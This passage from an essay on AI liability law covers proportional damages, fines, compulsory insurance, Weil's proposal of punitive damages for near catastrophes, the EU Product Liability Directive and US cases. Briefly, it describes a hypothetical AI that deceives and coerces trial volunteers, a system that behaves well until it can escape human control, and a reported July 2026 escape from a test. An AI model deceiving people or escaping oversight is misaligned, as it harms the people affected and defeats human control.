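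Sometimes victims know that a system may have hurt them but can't prove it. Suppose radiologists in a region normally miss 100 cancers a year, and a faulty AI system causes them to miss 30 more. Each of the 130 patients has a 23% chance of being one of the 30. Courts usually require a probability above 50%, so all 130 would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for 30 serious injuries. Shavell describes an alternative in which the developer pays each patient 23% of their loss, so that the total equals the harm from 30 missed cancers. Courts have sometimes used this approach when several manufacturers sold the same harmful drug. The approach requires a reliable estimate of how many extra errors the system causes, so error rates would help determine the damages.

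Liability fails most completely for catastrophes. If an AI system killed millions of people, no company or insurer could pay the damages, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. If so, ordinary damages would make developers pay for only a small part of the risk they create.

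### Fines for unsafe conduct

A regulator can collect a fine before anyone is hurt, when the amount is still small enough for a firm to pay. A firm with $1 million in assets could not pay $10 million in damages after an accident, but it could easily pay a few thousand dollars for skipping a required test.

The fine should account for what the firm will pay if harm occurs. Without a test, the firm expects to pay $1,000 of the $10,000 in expected harm, so a fine of $9,000 makes up the difference. With the basic test, it expects to pay $400 of $4,000, so the fine falls to $3,600. The firm's total cost is then $10,000 without the test and $6,000 with it, including the cost of testing, as in the table, so it will run the test. A richer firm that already expects to pay for all the harm should not face an extra fine of $10,000, because it would then pay for the same risk twice.

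The regulator would need good risk estimates to set such charges. Weil compares the charges with a carbon tax, which he supports. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can tax it by the tonne. AI has no such unit, because two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A regulator can still fine companies for conduct that is easy to identify, such as skipping a test they had promised to run.

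Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and the administrative costs. AI developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability, but they may also cause harm that they can't pay for or that victims can't trace to them, which favours regulation. A sensible combination would use liability for ordinary injuries and regulation for disasters and hidden harms.

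Weil places more weight on liability because it doesn't require the government to know which precautions work. He also warns that judges sometimes interpret safety regulations as replacing tort claims. A legislature can prevent this by stating in the law that victims keep their right to sue.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare, unaffordable payment into a regular bill. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

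The law has to make the insurance compulsory because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the firm with $1 million insured itself for $10 million, nine-tenths of its premium would cover losses it could never have paid.

Insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Suppose the firm must buy $10 million of cover. An insurer that can check whether the firm ran the basic test would charge a fair premium of $10,000 without it and $4,000 with it, so running the $2,000 test would save the firm $6,000 in premiums. An insurer that can't check would charge the same premium either way, and the firm would have no financial reason to run the test. It would then have even less incentive to be careful than an uninsured firm, which risks losing its own $1 million.

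Error rates are most useful to insurers when they come from tests that insurers can verify. If premiums depended only on past claims, a careless developer that had been lucky so far would pay too little.

Compulsory insurance also brings in an insurer with a reason to be cautious. The threat of liability will have little effect on developers who sincerely believe their systems are safe, as some may. Weil told AXRP that these developers would still have to convince an insurer, which would lose money if it underestimated the risk. He suggests that a regulator could set the required cover based on the worst harm a system might cause, and let the developer release the system if an insurer agrees to provide it. According to Harvard (2026), Weil's talk there in February was to include insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

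The requirement could also keep useful products off the market. A small firm may be unable to afford the premium for a product whose benefits exceed its expected harm, especially if the firm earns nothing before release. Insurers may refuse to cover new systems whose risks they can't estimate. They can also pay only a limited amount. Weil says that existing policies reach about $10 billion, which would cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life.

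### Damages for increased risk

Courts could also award damages to people whom a system endangered but did not hurt. Suppose a faulty medical device gives each of 10,000 patients a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million injury. The manufacturer could pay every patient $1,000 immediately, for a total of $10 million. On average, ten patients will be injured, so paying each of them $1 million would come to the same total.

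The deterrent effect is similar, but compensation is much worse. If the early payment replaces later claims, each of the ten injured patients has received $1,000 for a $1 million loss. If they can also sue for the full amount later, the manufacturer pays twice. A fund would avoid both problems if it charged the manufacturer the $10 million for the risk and paid only the patients who were injured.

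Some US states already allow a narrower form of liability before harm occurs. People whom a company has exposed to a toxic substance can recover the cost of medical tests before they become ill. If a hospital discovers that an AI system has been misreading scans, patients could similarly claim the cost of having a doctor recheck theirs. The amount is easy to prove, and the checks might find a missed tumour in time to treat it.

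### Punitive damages after a near catastrophe

For catastrophes, Weil proposes making developers pay when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them become ill. The company did not intend this, and it can't have been sure that a system that deceives and coerces people would not do something far worse.

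The patients would receive ordinary damages. The court would then add punitive damages based on how much risk of uninsurable harm the company took when it deployed the system, and how much the precautions that would have prevented this accident would also have reduced that risk. Weil wants the highest punitive damages for accidents closely related to a possible catastrophe, because that gives companies a reason to fix the underlying problem.

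In Weil's illustration, deploying a system carries a 0.01% risk of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At $10 million per life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. If only half of such deployments led to an accident that anyone could sue over, the punitive damages in each case would have to be double the $81 billion total, or $162 billion. Punitive damages are meant here to address harms too large to compensate, but an award of that size is itself far above the limit of existing insurance and more than most companies could pay.

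The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. In a post for LawAI, he adds that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks when smaller accidents are unlikely to give warning of them. Companies might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

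Juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Weil argues that their estimates needn't be accurate as long as they are not systematically too high or too low. But hindsight bias may inflate the estimated probability of a disaster that the accident brings to mind, so a risk estimate made before the accident would be a useful check.

Weil uses "near miss" for cases in which someone is hurt but the result could have been far worse. His proposal for punitive damages would do nothing about an error that harms nobody. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face had to deal with a breach of its systems, so it might have had a loss to sue over. However alarming the escape, if OpenAI's models had left their test without reaching anyone else's systems, nobody would have had a claim and no court could have awarded punitive damages.

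The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme with less room for discretion. He listed eight warning signs, such as an owner's failure to monitor the system, and would multiply damages by a fixed factor for each one that contributed to the harm. With a factor of two, three signs would raise damages to eight times the usual amount, and five signs to 32 times.

Hanson's formula would make awards easier to predict, which would help a company decide whether to release a system. Weil objects that the warning signs are often a matter of degree and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. A company could also create a serious danger that is not on the list. Weil's method measures the right thing but depends on figures that nobody can estimate well. He thinks a legislature could reasonably adopt a simpler formula if someone found one that tracked the risk closely enough.

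Existing law is an obstacle to both schemes. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages. Weil doubts that courts will drop the recklessness requirement. State legislatures could drop it, but the constitutional limit might still restrict the awards.

### The new European rules

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), are due to cover software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service on or after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

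The directive still requires harm, and it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system therefore has no claim under the directive for the rejection itself, although other laws may help. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

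Errors that hurt nobody can still help a later victim show that a product was defective. Courts must consider any recall when they decide this, so a company that had recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses would find it harder to defend itself if one of the cars hit a child. But a product is not defective merely because a better version appeared later.

Victims often can't examine an AI system, so the directive makes defects easier to prove. If a victim has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations, unless the company proves otherwise:

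- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A victim who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect can also rely on a presumption after showing that a defect was likely. That could help if a company kept no logs and so has little to disclose. The presumption about safety rules will be less useful at first because the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

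Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. This makes the directive less strict than the rule for explosives. An AI developer might argue that no existing test could have revealed a model's behaviour. But showing that its own engineers were unaware of the problem would not be enough, because the defence depends on what anyone could have known.

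The rules may not take effect everywhere on time, because each member state must pass its own law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third had published drafts. Faegre Drinker (2026) found later that month that many were making no progress. In a country that misses the deadline, victims will generally have to rely on existing national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

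The EU dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. It would have made negligence easier to prove by giving victims access to evidence and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal, and a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee later that year argued for strict liability for high-risk AI. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains that national law still largely governs claims outside the product liability rules.

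### Cases and bills in the United States

American courts are working out how to apply older rules, such as product liability, to AI. Companies can argue that software is a service or a form of speech rather than a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

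In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products in federal law and allow victims to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Both measures make it easier to hold a company responsible for harm, but neither gives damages to people whom an error endangered but did not harm.

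A Florida case against Tesla shows how closely American law ties even punishment to harm. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system, reached down for his phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible, making its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were a penalty for Tesla's conduct, which would have been the same if the road had been empty, but the jury could impose them only because the car had hit someone.
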